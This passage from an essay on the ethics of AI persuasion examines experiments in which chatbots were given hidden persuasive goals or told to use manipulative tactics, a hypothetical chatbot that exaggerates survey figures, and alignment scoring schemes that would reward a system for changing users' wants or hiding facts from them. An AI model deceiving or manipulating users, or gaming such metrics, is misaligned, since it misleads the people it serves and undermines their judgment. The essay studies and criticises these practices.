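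People in this experiment were more careful about what they would say in public. The researchers asked them to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and to say whether they would share it. Many fewer would share a post supporting a theory after hearing arguments against it, but only slightly more would after hearing arguments for it, even when their own belief had risen a lot. They may still have had doubts that the belief question didn't measure, or worried about looking foolish.

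### A persuader that can argue for anything

If a chatbot would have convinced someone of the opposite view just as easily, its success is no evidence of which view is right. Suppose Ruth finishes a conversation convinced that the United States should keep aid at its current level. The experiments on conspiracies undermine the inference that the chatbot's case was probably good because she is a careful person and it convinced her.

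We can put this in terms of odds. Let "convinced" mean that Ruth ends up believing a claim after the chatbot has argued for it:

odds that the claim is true, afterwards = odds beforehand × P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false).

If the chatbot argues equally well for true and false claims, the two probabilities are the same, the fraction equals 1, and the odds don't change. Suppose it argues for 100 claims, half of them true, and convinces Ruth of 60% of each kind. She ends up believing 30 true claims and 30 false ones, so each is still 50% likely to be false, as it was before the conversation.

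Now suppose another chatbot argues for all 50 true claims but refuses to argue for 40 of the 50 false ones. It also convinces Ruth 60% of the time. She ends up with 30 true beliefs and 6 false ones, so 83% of her new beliefs are true. She hasn't become any better at judging arguments. Being convinced is now good evidence that a claim is true because the chatbot is selective about what it argues for, as GPT-5.2 was. But she can rely on this evidence only if she knows which kind of chatbot she is talking to.

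This argument concerns only the bare fact that Ruth is convinced, and she usually has more than that to go on. If she can check that aid has cost $175 billion and see for herself why that matters, she has a reason for her new view that doesn't depend on who told her. So she can still listen to the chatbot, just as we listen to barristers even though a good one can argue either side of a case. The chatbot's skill is a problem for the parts she can't check, where she has to go by how convincing it sounded. That is a poor guide, since people hardly notice when a persuader says false things. In court, by contrast, each barrister has an opponent with a strong motive to expose their mistakes.

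Another objection is that AI doesn't argue equally well for both sides. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, arguments against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for one moved only 7% that far. A shift that large might therefore give someone some evidence that she has heard the better case. If she was equally likely to hear either side, the chance that she heard the case against the conspiracy theory would be about 70%.

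However, the scale may explain part of this difference. Participants started at 55 on average, and someone starting there could fall by 55 points but rise by only 45. Someone who started above 60 couldn't rise by 40 points. Even if the difference is real, it doesn't help the much larger number of people who moved a little.

The argument applies to Walter's chatbot. That Ruth changed her mind is no evidence that option 4 is right, because the opposite arguments persuaded people like Carl just as well.

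This shows that the chatbot's defenders can't cite the number of people it persuaded as evidence that its arguments were good, though it doesn't show that the chatbot manipulated her.

### Whether manipulative tactics do the work

AI may persuade people mainly through less reputable tactics rather than facts. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3 Pro bear on this. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden goal about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement in conversations with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. In one condition, they also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as making people feel guilty or afraid. In another, they told it only to pursue the goal without inventing facts or deceiving anyone. A third group read cards with one-sided information instead of talking to an AI. The study had 10,101 participants in total.

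In the conversations about public policy, a second model checked the persuading model's replies for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model had been told to use them and in 8.8% when it hadn't. Both versions of the persuading model changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant.

The results were less uniform on the other topics. The version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening people's existing preferences about investments and at reversing their preferences about supplements. So how often a model manipulates doesn't reliably predict how well it persuades, though manipulative tactics may sometimes help.

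Some tactics may even backfire. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other people or made them doubt their surroundings, such as the institutions and sources they relied on. These are only correlations, so they don't show that the tactics caused the difference. A model might, for example, appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

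On the whole, these results count against the idea that AI persuades mainly by exploiting emotional weaknesses, but they don't show that people were persuaded fairly. Even the version without manipulative instructions had a hidden goal and argued for only one side, and the list of eight tactics doesn't cover leaving out the other side's best evidence.

The cards are an imperfect comparison because they were one-sided too. We can learn from the experiment whether a conversation persuades people better than a slanted leaflet does, but we need a different standard to judge whether the conversation leads them away from what a fair presentation would support.

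### Comparing the result with deliberation

Tarsney's standard, what people would endorse after reflection, takes too much work to apply at scale. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses an existing substitute, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions about policies, studies balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same questions again. The results give some idea of what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly.

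The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals concerned taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and the behaviour of AI chatbots. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a group of related proposals with their model, and the rest discussed travel.

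For each proposal, the team compared the average change after these conversations with the average change in the original poll. The more support a proposal had gained among the deliberating citizens, the more it tended to gain among people who had talked to an AI, both for the proposals about American politics and for those about chatbots. There was no such relation among the people who had discussed travel, so just using a chatbot doesn't explain it. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some of them much more than others.

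But the conversations with an AI didn't bring people's opinions closer together. In the polls, the spread of opinion on a proposal had narrowed, and the gap between the average Democrat and Republican had shrunk by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After people talked to an AI, the spread grew slightly, though not clearly more than in the travel group, and the gap between the parties stayed about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which fellow citizens with opposing views are less likely to do. The study didn't test this.

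Average opinion can shift by the same amount in two groups even if different people changed their minds. Suppose half of a group is at 2 on a proposal and the other half is at 8, so the average is 5. In a deliberative poll, the people at 2 hear new arguments and move to 4. In conversations with an AI, the people at 8 hear their own views confirmed and move to 10. The average rises to 6 in both cases, but disagreement narrows in the poll and widens with the AI. Only in the poll did anyone respond to an argument they found uncomfortable. The actual results were less extreme, since the relation between the AI results and the poll results also held when the researchers grouped people by party or starting opinion.

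The models shifted people's opinions in the same direction as balanced briefings and discussion had shifted citizens' opinions. That would be surprising if the models had persuaded people mainly by exploiting whatever weaknesses they found. The most natural explanation is that both groups learned some of the same relevant things. However, the models may also have absorbed the outlook of the kind of experts who write briefings, in which case both groups would shift the same way even where the experts were wrong.

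Matching the poll tells us much less about how any one person changed her mind. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model might produce the same shift as deliberation in a very different way. If deliberation had raised support for a carbon tax, a chatbot that invented statistics in favour of the tax would also match the poll. So would one that had the poll's result and moved people toward it by whatever means worked best. A person persuaded by either chatbot would hold the view that informed citizens tend to reach, without having any of their reasons for it.

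For this reason, the researchers advise developers not to train models to score well on the comparison. It is more useful as a warning sign. A mismatch doesn't prove harm, since the model may have information that the deliberating citizens lacked. But if a model kept moving people in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll, especially in a direction that benefited its maker, that would be a good reason to read the conversations and find out how.

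## Whether a good aim makes a difference

Few people would defend a chatbot that changed people's opinions for its maker's profit. Walter's chatbot had a public purpose, and people may feel that this excuses a lot.

A midpoint persuader might also try to lower hostility. In a hypothetical case, it talks to Ruth, a Democrat, when 45% of Republicans want aid to Ukraine to stay at its current level or rise. The chatbot argues for option 4, which keeps aid at its current level, and mentions that most Republicans support at least that much. Ruth moves from 6 to 5 and feels warmer toward Republicans. The chatbot has done some good, but it has also misled her slightly, because 45% is not a majority.

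It could have misled her without saying anything false, for instance by quoting only Republicans who support aid. Thomas Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that people who choose which arguments each audience sees are liable to mislead those audiences, even if they use only rational persuasion.

### How strong the objection to manipulation is

The strictest view is that manipulation is always wrong, whatever good it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this with another story about Irving and Tonya. Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who could get her to reveal where it is by manipulating her. Few people think he should let the bomb go off rather than manipulate her. Kant held that lying is wrong even in cases like this, but hardly any philosophers say the same about manipulation.

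If manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, Irving may manipulate Tonya because the lives at stake outweigh the wrong. He still has a reason not to, so he should use an honest method if he has one that works. This requirement is hard for the chatbot to meet. If Ruth had thought that only 20% of Republicans supported aid, the true figure of 45% would have surprised her without any exaggeration. Suppose the true figure would have made her five points warmer toward Republicans and the exaggerated one made her six points warmer. The chatbot's defender then has to show that the one extra point justified deceiving her, since the true figure would have produced the other five.

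The defender also has to consider the harms. Breakey points out that a belief someone acquires in this way is fragile, because she can't defend it when the missing evidence turns up, and that she will probably resent whoever kept that evidence from her. If Ruth later sees the survey, she may trust both the chatbot and Republicans less than before. Klenk mentions that, over time, people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may get worse at judging for themselves. These harms have to be weighed against a benefit that may not last, since most of the warmth in the final study by Lira Luttges and colleagues had gone within a week.

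Other philosophers treat manipulation as presumptively wrong, but think that some situations defeat the presumption completely, leaving no wrong to outweigh. For example, an actor who plays on the audience's emotions and a footballer who pretends to go left have no reason to look for a more honest method. Marcia Baron combines the two ideas. She thinks that some settings defeat the presumption, and that everywhere else manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, which other reasons can outweigh.

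The footballer's feint seems harmless because everyone on the pitch knows that feints are part of the game. Ruth has not joined a game in which chatbots may exaggerate, and a worthy cause doesn't change that. So on Baron's view, the chatbot's aim can count in its favour but can't remove the objection.

Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is wrong in itself. She thinks wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right, so we would have to ask which of Ruth's rights the chatbot infringed. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. He notes that Gibert's counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games. These activities have their own rules about what one may do to an opponent, so we can learn little from them about a conversation without such rules.

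Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, defends the most permissive view. He argues that manipulation isn't even a pro tanto wrong, because no feature that might make it wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. He also denies that it is bad in itself. People use small manipulations all the time to calm someone's insecurities or get past an awkward moment, and he thinks cooperation depends on them, especially where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, he says manipulation plays a similar role in political relations.

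The chatbot's manipulation may be wrong even if manipulation in general isn't. Cohen's view might seem to favour the chatbot, since hostility between parties is a kind of social friction, but telling Ruth that 45% is "most" is deception, one of the features Cohen lists. It also isn't clear that rational persuasion would have failed, since accurate facts persuaded people in many of the experiments. His view gives more support to the receptive chatbot that Hruschka and Appel tested, which acknowledged people's points and hedged its own. That manner may have made disagreement easier to bear, and it didn't require any false statements.

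Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the two parties, which helps to explain the difference. A shy guest expects a host to be a little too complimentary, while Ruth expects a chatbot that tells her what Republicans think to be accurate.

### Barnhill's self-interest clause

On these views, a good aim may excuse manipulation. Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition raises the possibility that some well-meant influence isn't manipulation at all. She defined manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the relevant ideals, in a way that typically works against the person's interests or is likely to do so in the particular context.

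Ruth's new belief about Republicans is false, so it falls short of the ideal for beliefs. But she may well be better off for holding it, since she is less angry and perhaps gets on better with her neighbours. If she is better off, the chatbot may not have manipulated her.

The clause has some merit. Suppose a friend tells a nervous bride that nobody noticed her stumble. The bride now has a false belief, but it would be odd to say her friend manipulated her. Barnhill's definition can explain why, and also why "manipulation" usually sounds like an accusation.

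However, the definition still covers a false belief that happens to be good for Ruth if beliefs of that kind are typically bad for people. A defender of the chatbot would have to show that people generally benefit from mistakes about their political opponents. That seems doubtful, because people who misjudge their opponents will also misjudge which compromises those opponents would accept.

A bigger problem is that most political opinions have very little to do with self-interest. Ruth's life will be much the same whether she wants aid at 6 or at 5, because one person's opinion hardly affects the policy. Suppose an arms manufacturer's chatbot uses invented atrocities to move her to 7. Her beliefs are badly wrong, but she is no worse off. A definition that exempts this chatbot misses a clear case of political manipulation.

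Under the clause, the same message can also count as manipulation of one person but not of another. Suppose a chatbot falsely claims that a tax cut would close the local hospital, and both a rich voter and a poor voter turn against the cut. The rich voter would have gained from the cut and the poor voter would have lost. If we judge by each person's interests in that context, the chatbot manipulated only the rich voter, even though both believed the same lie.

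We could repair the definition by replacing the person's self-interest with what they are trying to do. Ruth is trying to work out how much aid is right, and the poor voter is trying to find out what the tax cut would do. False information hinders them even when it leaves them no worse off. The bride's friend still wouldn't be manipulating her then, since the bride was trying to enjoy her wedding. But the exaggerating chatbot would no longer be exempt, so the original clause is a defect when the definition is applied to civic persuasion.

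### Nudges and the crowded train

One defence of nudges is that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, and a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. If people will be influenced anyway, it seems reasonable to choose the influence that helps them.

A chatbot's defender could say the same. Every conversation has to start somewhere, and nobody can present every argument about aid to Ukraine.

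The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this defence with a story about a crowded subway car. Jones and a rival are both on their way to a job interview. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, and Jones uses this as cover to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes. His rival would have been bumped in any case, but that doesn't excuse a deliberate shove.

Jones acts out of selfishness, so the story doesn't show what we should think of a well-meant shove. Suppose he instead sees that a stranger is about to miss her stop and bumps her out onto the right platform. She might be grateful, but he could have told her it was her stop. Now suppose the car is too full and, to make everyone else more comfortable, he bumps out a passenger who wants to stay on. She has a serious complaint, even if the remaining passengers gain more in total than she loses.

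The defence is also weaker for a chatbot than for a cafeteria. A cafeteria manager has only one shelf at eye level, but a chatbot can give every user the main arguments on both sides and pick at random which side comes first. The order may still influence each person, but nobody has chosen in which direction, and the effects will roughly cancel out across many users. Ruth's chatbot had to begin with some argument, but it didn't have to leave out all the arguments on Carl's list.

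### Persuasion for other people's benefit

Paternalistic nudges are meant to benefit the person being nudged, typically in her health or savings, while civic persuasion is often meant more to benefit everyone else. Walter wanted people to move toward the middle because a less polarized country is a public good.

Writers on nudges sometimes use one term for what benefits the person and what benefits the public. Peter John, a political scientist, describes nudges as helping people achieve "socially desirable outcomes", which might benefit either or both. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein separates the two. He discusses how far governments should protect people from their own mistakes, and says in passing that nudges are not enough for externalities, the harm people's choices do to others.

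It matters who benefits, because the main excuse for paternalism is that the person herself gains. That is a weak excuse for civic persuasion. Suppose a chatbot persuades a million people to give up an opinion, and each loses 1 unit of value by doing so. Each change of opinion also makes the country slightly calmer, which is worth 0.00001 units to each of them. Ruth, one of the million, loses 1 unit by changing her mind and gains 0.00001, so nobody could say that the chatbot persuaded her for her own good. But her change is worth 10 units to the million people together.

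If all of them change, each gains 10 units and loses 1. A defender can therefore say that the scheme as a whole is good for Ruth, although her own part in it isn't. We justify taxes the same way. Each taxpayer would be better off keeping her money while everyone else paid, but she is better off if everyone pays than if nobody does.

The comparison with taxes supports a different defence, based on public authority rather than the person's own good. Nys and Engelen argue in *Judging Nudging* that a health nudge can be the legitimate outcome of a genuinely democratic procedure even if it violates some people's autonomy. Walter had no such authority, though a public agency might obtain it.

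Even then, persuasion differs from a tax. A taxpayer can still think the tax is a mistake and vote against it. A chatbot that moves Ruth toward current policy changes the opinion she would use to judge that policy and the government that paid for the chatbot.

Renzo holds that paternalistic manipulation is wrong because the paternalist, though he makes the other person's happiness his own end, still imposes that end on her instead of leaving her free to choose. Someone who manipulates Ruth for the sake of the country also imposes an end on her, and that end may not include her happiness.

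Breakey considers a persuader who hides evidence to improve the world. He allows that this might be justified in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes, but thinks that good consequences don't ordinarily entitle us to override someone's consent and autonomy. He adds that such persuaders need to be extremely confident that they are right, and that people tend to overrate their own rationality and underrate other people's. Political hostility is a serious problem, but a conversation that makes one person five points warmer for a few weeks is not much like the urgent, high-stakes cases he has in mind.

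### When honest arguments are unwelcome

Suppose the makers of the chatbot act on all this, so that it gives Ruth the 45% figure and uses only sound arguments. She might still have a complaint. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic if the persuader distrusts her ability to decide, offers the reasons because of that distrust, conveys it to her, and intrudes on something that is hers to decide. For example, a mother might email her adult son a list of reasons not to marry his fiancée. The reasons may all be good, but by sending the list she tells him that she doubts he has thought about it.

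*The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite idea, that trying to change someone's mind with reasons is an essential way of recognising her as a rational agent. Both ideas can be right. The mother treats her son as someone who can respond to reasons, which she wouldn't do if she hid his passport before the wedding. But she also suggests that he couldn't have found these reasons without her.

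How far Tsai's worry applies to Ruth's chatbot depends on why it argues with her. When Walter wrote its instructions, he assumed that everyone who wasn't at option 4 should move there, though nobody had heard their reasons yet. This may reflect a lack of interest in how well Ruth had thought about aid more than distrust of her in particular. The worry is more serious if a designer withholds Carl's arguments because he thinks Ruth would give them too much weight, since he has then judged that she can't be trusted with both sides.

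Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning roughly that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve what she believes or knows. This fits chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories. It fits an AI that persuades people toward the middle only if the designer has reason to think people there are better informed.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, agrees with him that rational persuasion isn't always respectful, but argues that the wrong lies in going against the person's will. If that is correct, the mother wrongs her son because he didn't want her opinion, and she would have done nothing wrong if he had asked for it.

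### Agreeing to be persuaded

Ruth could likewise sign up for a service that challenges her political views once a week. She would then have invited the arguments, so they would no longer intrude on her or go against her will. Any remaining problem would be one of attitude, such as condescension, which a tutor can show even to a paying student.

People can consent even to a one-sided selection of evidence. Breakey gives the example of a jury. Courts keep certain kinds of evidence from jurors, such as a defendant's past misconduct, because jurors might give it too much weight. Jurors know about these rules, so they know what kind of evidence may be missing, even though they don't know what the court has left out of their trial. They can accept the arrangement because they want a just verdict. Ruth could likewise agree to hear only the case against her own view, knowing that people on the other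 side will hear the case against theirs.

However, a persuader may be reluctant to ask for consent. Breakey says that withholding evidence to persuade someone fails a "sunlight test", because it can't work if the person understands and consents to it. The experiments suggest that this claim is too strong for one-sided persuasion in general. In Orchinik and Rand's study, warnings halved the chatbots' effect but didn't remove it. A designer who asks for consent should expect to persuade fewer people, but has little reason to object to losing those who would have refused.

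Consent also has to be specific enough. The people on r/changemyview had invited strangers to argue with them, but they had not agreed to hear from machines posing as people. The voters in the study by Velez and colleagues had agreed that they might encounter persuasive information. That is better than no consent, but they weren't told the topic or that the assistant would argue against their own view. Since people can change their minds about taking part, Ruth must be able to stop the weekly arguments whenever she likes.

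The harder case is someone who has chosen a goal but not the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He probably does the right thing on balance, and he is helping her carry out her own choice, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. Similarly, if Ruth has resolved to be less angry with Republicans, a chatbot that makes her less angry serves her own aim. This improves the case for the chatbot, but it doesn't justify telling her that 45% is "most".

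She could give that permission too, perhaps by ticking a box that lets the service describe Republicans a little too favorably if this calms her down. She would then have no more reason to complain than someone who buys a ticket to see a magician. But she will also vote and argue with her friends based on what the chatbot told her, and they haven't given permission.

### What alignment adds

Some people hope that better AI will make these questions less pressing. They reason that a system aligned with its user will help her get what she wants, and that she will then have nothing to complain about.

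The trouble is that a conversation can change what she wants. Suppose we score a system by the distance between the level of aid Ruth wants and the level her country provides:

gap = |what she wants − what she gets|.

Ruth wants 6 and the policy is at 4, so the gap is 2. The system could help her campaign until the policy reaches 6, or it could persuade her to want 4. Either would close the gap, and persuading Ruth is much easier than changing American foreign policy. Scoring a system this way would reward it for doing what Walter's chatbot did.

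Alignment researchers have proposed several ways around this. One is to score the system against what the person wanted before the conversation, or would have wanted if the system had done nothing. The system then gains nothing by persuading Ruth to lower her answer. But suppose she would lower it from 6 to 5 if she learned that aid had cost $175 billion. A rule meant to prevent manipulation would then give the system a reason to hide that relevant fact from her.

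Defenders of this proposal reply that it should hold only people's basic values fixed and let their plans change. If someone sets out to buy milk and learns that the shop is closed, she changes her plan but still wants the milk. Ruth's 6 is also a plan, based on how much she cares about deterring invasions and what she believes aid costs. A system that corrects her belief about the cost helps her act on her values.

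This is a good reply, and it accounts for much of what we call advice, but it works less well when a person's values aren't settled. Ruth may never have asked herself how much deterring an invasion is worth compared with schools at home. If she first works this out while talking to a chatbot, there is no earlier answer to hold fixed. The rule would also forbid conversations that change people's values for the better, such as one that leads someone to care about refugees he had never thought about.

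Another proposal is to compare the result with what she would conclude after long reflection, which resembles Tarsney's standard. But her conclusion may depend on the order she meets the arguments in. Suppose she would settle at 6 if she began with the accounts of refugees and at 4 if she began with the budget. Whoever chooses the order then determines her answer, and can truthfully say that she endorses it on reflection. We could use the spread of answers across many orders as the standard, but we would then have to decide which orders count, and people with different values may disagree about that.

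A third idea is to build systems that provide information but aren't designed to produce any particular opinion. This would rule out midpoint persuaders. Critics object that it would also rule out good teaching, because teachers have to care what their students end up believing. If a student misunderstands, a good teacher tries another explanation. We could allow a system to aim at understanding while forbidding it to aim at a conclusion. That would help with questions like aid to Ukraine, where two people can understand everything and still disagree. It helps less with matters of fact, because a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants his listeners to understand and tries new explanations until they do.

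Some alignment researchers conclude that manipulation has no precise definition that an AI could be built to follow. They think our ordinary idea of it depends on a doubtful picture of free will, in which a choice is really Ruth's only if it begins with her rather than with someone else. The better a system can predict her, the less useful this picture is, because all her choices will look like the results of things that have happened to her, including the system's own messages.

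One reply is that we can describe many cases of manipulation without mentioning free will. Someone tells Ruth things that are false or incomplete, she predictably forms a wrong belief, and her actions then serve that person's aims instead of her own. This description fits the arms manufacturer's chatbot well, even if everything Ruth does has a cause. It doesn't fit a system that changes her aims, because afterwards she is acting on her own aims.

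Others reply that we can manage without a precise definition. People draw the line between advice and manipulation case by case, and training systems on those judgments might work well enough. The objection is that the judgments can drift. People tend to say "advice" when they like an influence and "manipulation" when they don't, so a system that gradually changed what they liked would also change what they counted as manipulation.

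Developers could reduce this risk by asking people for their judgments before a system can influence them. Ruth could read the system prompt before the conversation and say whether she would want to talk to a chatbot with those instructions. Her approval afterwards would be worth much less, because someone whose values a chatbot has changed will probably be glad that it did.

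## Whether agreement is a proper aim

Suppose Ruth reads the whole system prompt in advance, thinks it over and agrees to the conversation. The chatbot gives her only sound arguments, and she moves from 6 to 5. It would be hard to say that anyone manipulated her. Someone could still object that bringing people into agreement, or to the middle, is the wrong job to give a machine.

### Speaking to reach understanding

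Jürgen Habermas, after whom Tessler's team named its mediator, distinguished two ways of using language to influence what other people do. In communicative action, people try to reach an understanding by giving each other reasons, and each is open to being convinced. In strategic action, the speaker has already settled on a result and uses words to get it. Habermas treated manipulation as a kind of strategic action in which the speaker hides what he is doing.

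Offering a reason you believe is good and saying whatever will win agreement can sound alike. Carl might tell Ruth that aid has cost about $175 billion because he thinks this is a good reason to send less. If she showed him that the sum mattered less than he thought, he would reconsider. But he might also say it because he wants her signature on a petition. In that case, if she answered his point, he would look for another that persuaded her.

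Walter's chatbot was acting strategically, since nothing Ruth said could have changed its goal. Her consent doesn't change that, though it does mean the strategy isn't hidden from her. Open strategic action is often harmless, as when two people haggle over the price of a car.

The Habermas Machine is harder to classify. Critiques change its statements, but a critique matters only if it affects how much the members are likely to endorse the next draft. Suppose a draft says that turnout rose in every country that lowered the voting age, and one of the five members points out that this is false. Someone trying to reach an understanding would remove the sentence because it was false, but a version that keeps it may still win if the other four members like it.

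A defender could reply that a mediator isn't a party to the argument, so it has no more need to understand the members than a ballot box does, and that what matters is whether the members reason with each other. But they never talk to each other, so any reasoning between them must pass through the drafts. Some evidently does, since participants often said in surveys after the sessions that they had learned about other viewpoints. They almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. Still, members couldn't ask each other what they meant or hear each other's answers to their critiques.

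Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, used Habermas's theory to study how language models persuade. They took 13,504 posts on social and political topics from r/changemyview, all written before 2016, and had three models write a counterargument to each. They compared these counterarguments with human comments that had changed a poster's mind, using classifiers to check every text for nine social signals, such as conveying knowledge, expressing trust in the other person or pointing out something in common.

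Nearly all the models' messages expressed trust, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. In the successful human comments, trust was the second rarest signal. Those comments conveyed more knowledge and similarity than unsuccessful ones, and the models' messages conveyed less of both. Yet when raters compared 100 pairs of arguments, they judged GPT-3.5's more likely to change the poster's mind in 83% of cases.

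The raters were guessing about someone else's mind, and the models are several generations old, so the 83% is weak evidence of how well current models persuade. The overuse of trust is more relevant to Habermas's distinction. A classifier can detect wording, but whether speech is communicative depends on the speaker's aim. The researchers' prompt told the models that they had one chance to change the person's view. The models therefore had a strategic task but used the phrases of someone seeking an understanding, and people can't tell from such phrases which kind of conversation they are in.

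### Openness to agreement and the production of agreement

In April 2025 Habermas publicly distanced himself from the machine. He argued that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and were apparently using his name for promotion, according to a *Süddeutsche Zeitung* report summarised in the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use his name for any project or service in the future.

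Palomo Hernández (2025) suggests in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that Tessler's team may have misunderstood Habermas. The team credits him with the idea that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas meant that people who argue in good faith have to be open to agreement. Two historians who disagree about the causes of a war each assume that evidence could convince the other, or they would have no reason to present any. Their discussion hasn't failed if they still disagree at the end. If a sponsor paid them for every point they agreed on, they would probably sign more joint statements and learn less from each other.

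Palomo Hernández thinks the machine resembles the sponsor. It chooses a group statement by election, and an election always has a winner, so it returns a statement even when the members have nothing in common. He adds that participants only write and evaluate, and never argue with one another. He also objects to how the team chose the topics. A language model proposed questions based on examples the designers had written, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. The political theorist Robert Dahl held that members of a democratic association should decide for themselves what goes on the agenda.

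Palomo Hernández acknowledges that the objection about the agenda applies more to the experiments than to the machine, because a group could use the machine on its own questions. His point about elections is stronger, though organisers can see from the ratings when members dislike the winning statement. He goes too far when he says that people changed their minds because the machine imposed a potential agreement on them, and not because of any argument. The group statements contained arguments that may have persuaded people, though it may also have mattered that the machine presented its text as common ground.

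Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic. He thinks AI can benefit deliberation, but he asks what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whether that agreement is morally inclusive, and what kind of rationality the generator assumes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, reports that Volpe is concerned with communicative autonomy, which people lose when they can't contest how a system has represented them.

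For example, a member of the group discussing the voting age who endorses the compromise may not know which of her reasons it reflects, or why the machine dropped the others. If the five members had worked out the same text by talking to each other, each could explain to a neighbour why they settled on those terms.

### The value of open conflict

Some critics would object to the machine even if it represented everyone perfectly. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict permanently. If he was right, people can listen to each other carefully and still disagree. Wichers thinks the merit of democracy is that it lets people lose without giving up their cause. The opposition keeps its rights, courts can review what the majority has done, and the next election may reverse it. The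 designers of a machine built to produce agreement decide what deliberation is for before it begins, and voters can't remove them.

She contrasts it with a chatbot that the Japanese party Team Mirai used before a lower house election in 2026. The chatbot explained the party's proposals, took more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Many voters wanted relief from rising prices, and other parties were promising to cut the consumption tax. The chatbot helped Team Mirai notice a sizeable minority who doubted that a cut was wise, partly because the tax pays for social programmes. The party chose to represent them and won 11 seats. The AI made a disagreement more visible, and voters then decided what to do about it.

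In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand each other's values, so a procedure that avoids them loses some of the most useful parts of deliberation. Tessler's team measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect or understand their opponents. Sætra also worries that people who regard an AI's statements as neutral will examine them less critically.

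Wichers says the problem is "categorical", because every AI system has to optimise for something. But this would also count against systems she approves of, such as one that maps a disagreement for politicians and citizens without choosing a side, since that system has an aim too. Her objection is better understood as an objection to making agreement the aim.

### When the middle is a bad place to end

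The aim of agreement is easiest to question when one side is right about the facts. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna imagines health officials using AI to win support for a new vaccine, which has to reach more than 95% of people to stop a disease from spreading. Suppose instead that a town uses a midpoint persuader while deciding how strictly its schools should require such a vaccine.

If nobody were vaccinated, each patient would infect 20 others. If the vaccine fully protects those who receive it, the number of people each patient infects is

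R = 20 × (1 − share vaccinated).

An outbreak dies out only if R is below 1, which requires a share above 95%. The town has a scale of seven options:

- Option 1 leaves the decision to parents, and 70% of children get the vaccine. R is 6.
- Option 4 requires the vaccine but lets parents sign a form to opt out, and 85% get it. R is 3.
- Option 7 requires it for every child who can safely have it, and 97% get it. R is 0.6.

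Under Option 4, the apparent compromise, each patient still infects three others and outbreaks keep growing. The town accepts some compulsion without getting the protection meant to justify it.

Someone can accept all these figures and still oppose compulsion, so the facts don't settle the policy. But a resident might start at 7 because she has worked out that coverage must pass 95%. The persuader would try to persuade her to move to 4, perhaps with accurate information about side effects and the cost of enforcement. It would do the same to a resident who had picked 7 without thinking.

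The middle can also be wrong when a minority's rights are in dispute. Suppose a group of five is discussing whether a small religious congregation may rent the town hall on the same terms as everyone else. One of the five belongs to the congregation, and the other four want to keep it out. Put equal terms at 100 and a complete ban at 0. A mediator that gives the minority's position a weight equal to its share of the group will produce a statement at

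0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20.

Proportional weight seems fair when a group is choosing what colour to paint the hall, but here it gives the congregation only a fifth of a right that everyone else has in full. Doubling the minority's weight would raise that only to two fifths. The member could refuse to endorse the statement, but the congregation's right shouldn't depend on how well one person bargains.

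Designers could keep such questions from the machine, much as Hruschka and Appel excluded racist and sexist positions from the disagreements they wanted to soften. This is sensible, but designers would have to judge which disputes are open to compromise. The four members who want the ban may say that this is an ordinary dispute about the use of a public building, while the fifth says it is about equal treatment. A designer who lets the machine seek a compromise has accepted the four members' view that the dispute is an ordinary one.

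Moderation is therefore a substantive position. Recommending an option because it is moderate assumes that the right answer lies between the extremes. That assumption may be true, but it needs an argument. In the United States in the 1850s, leaving slavery alone where it already existed was a moderate position between abolishing it and extending it to new territories. The moderate option that Walter's chatbot recommended was to change nothing.

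### Who supplies the arguments

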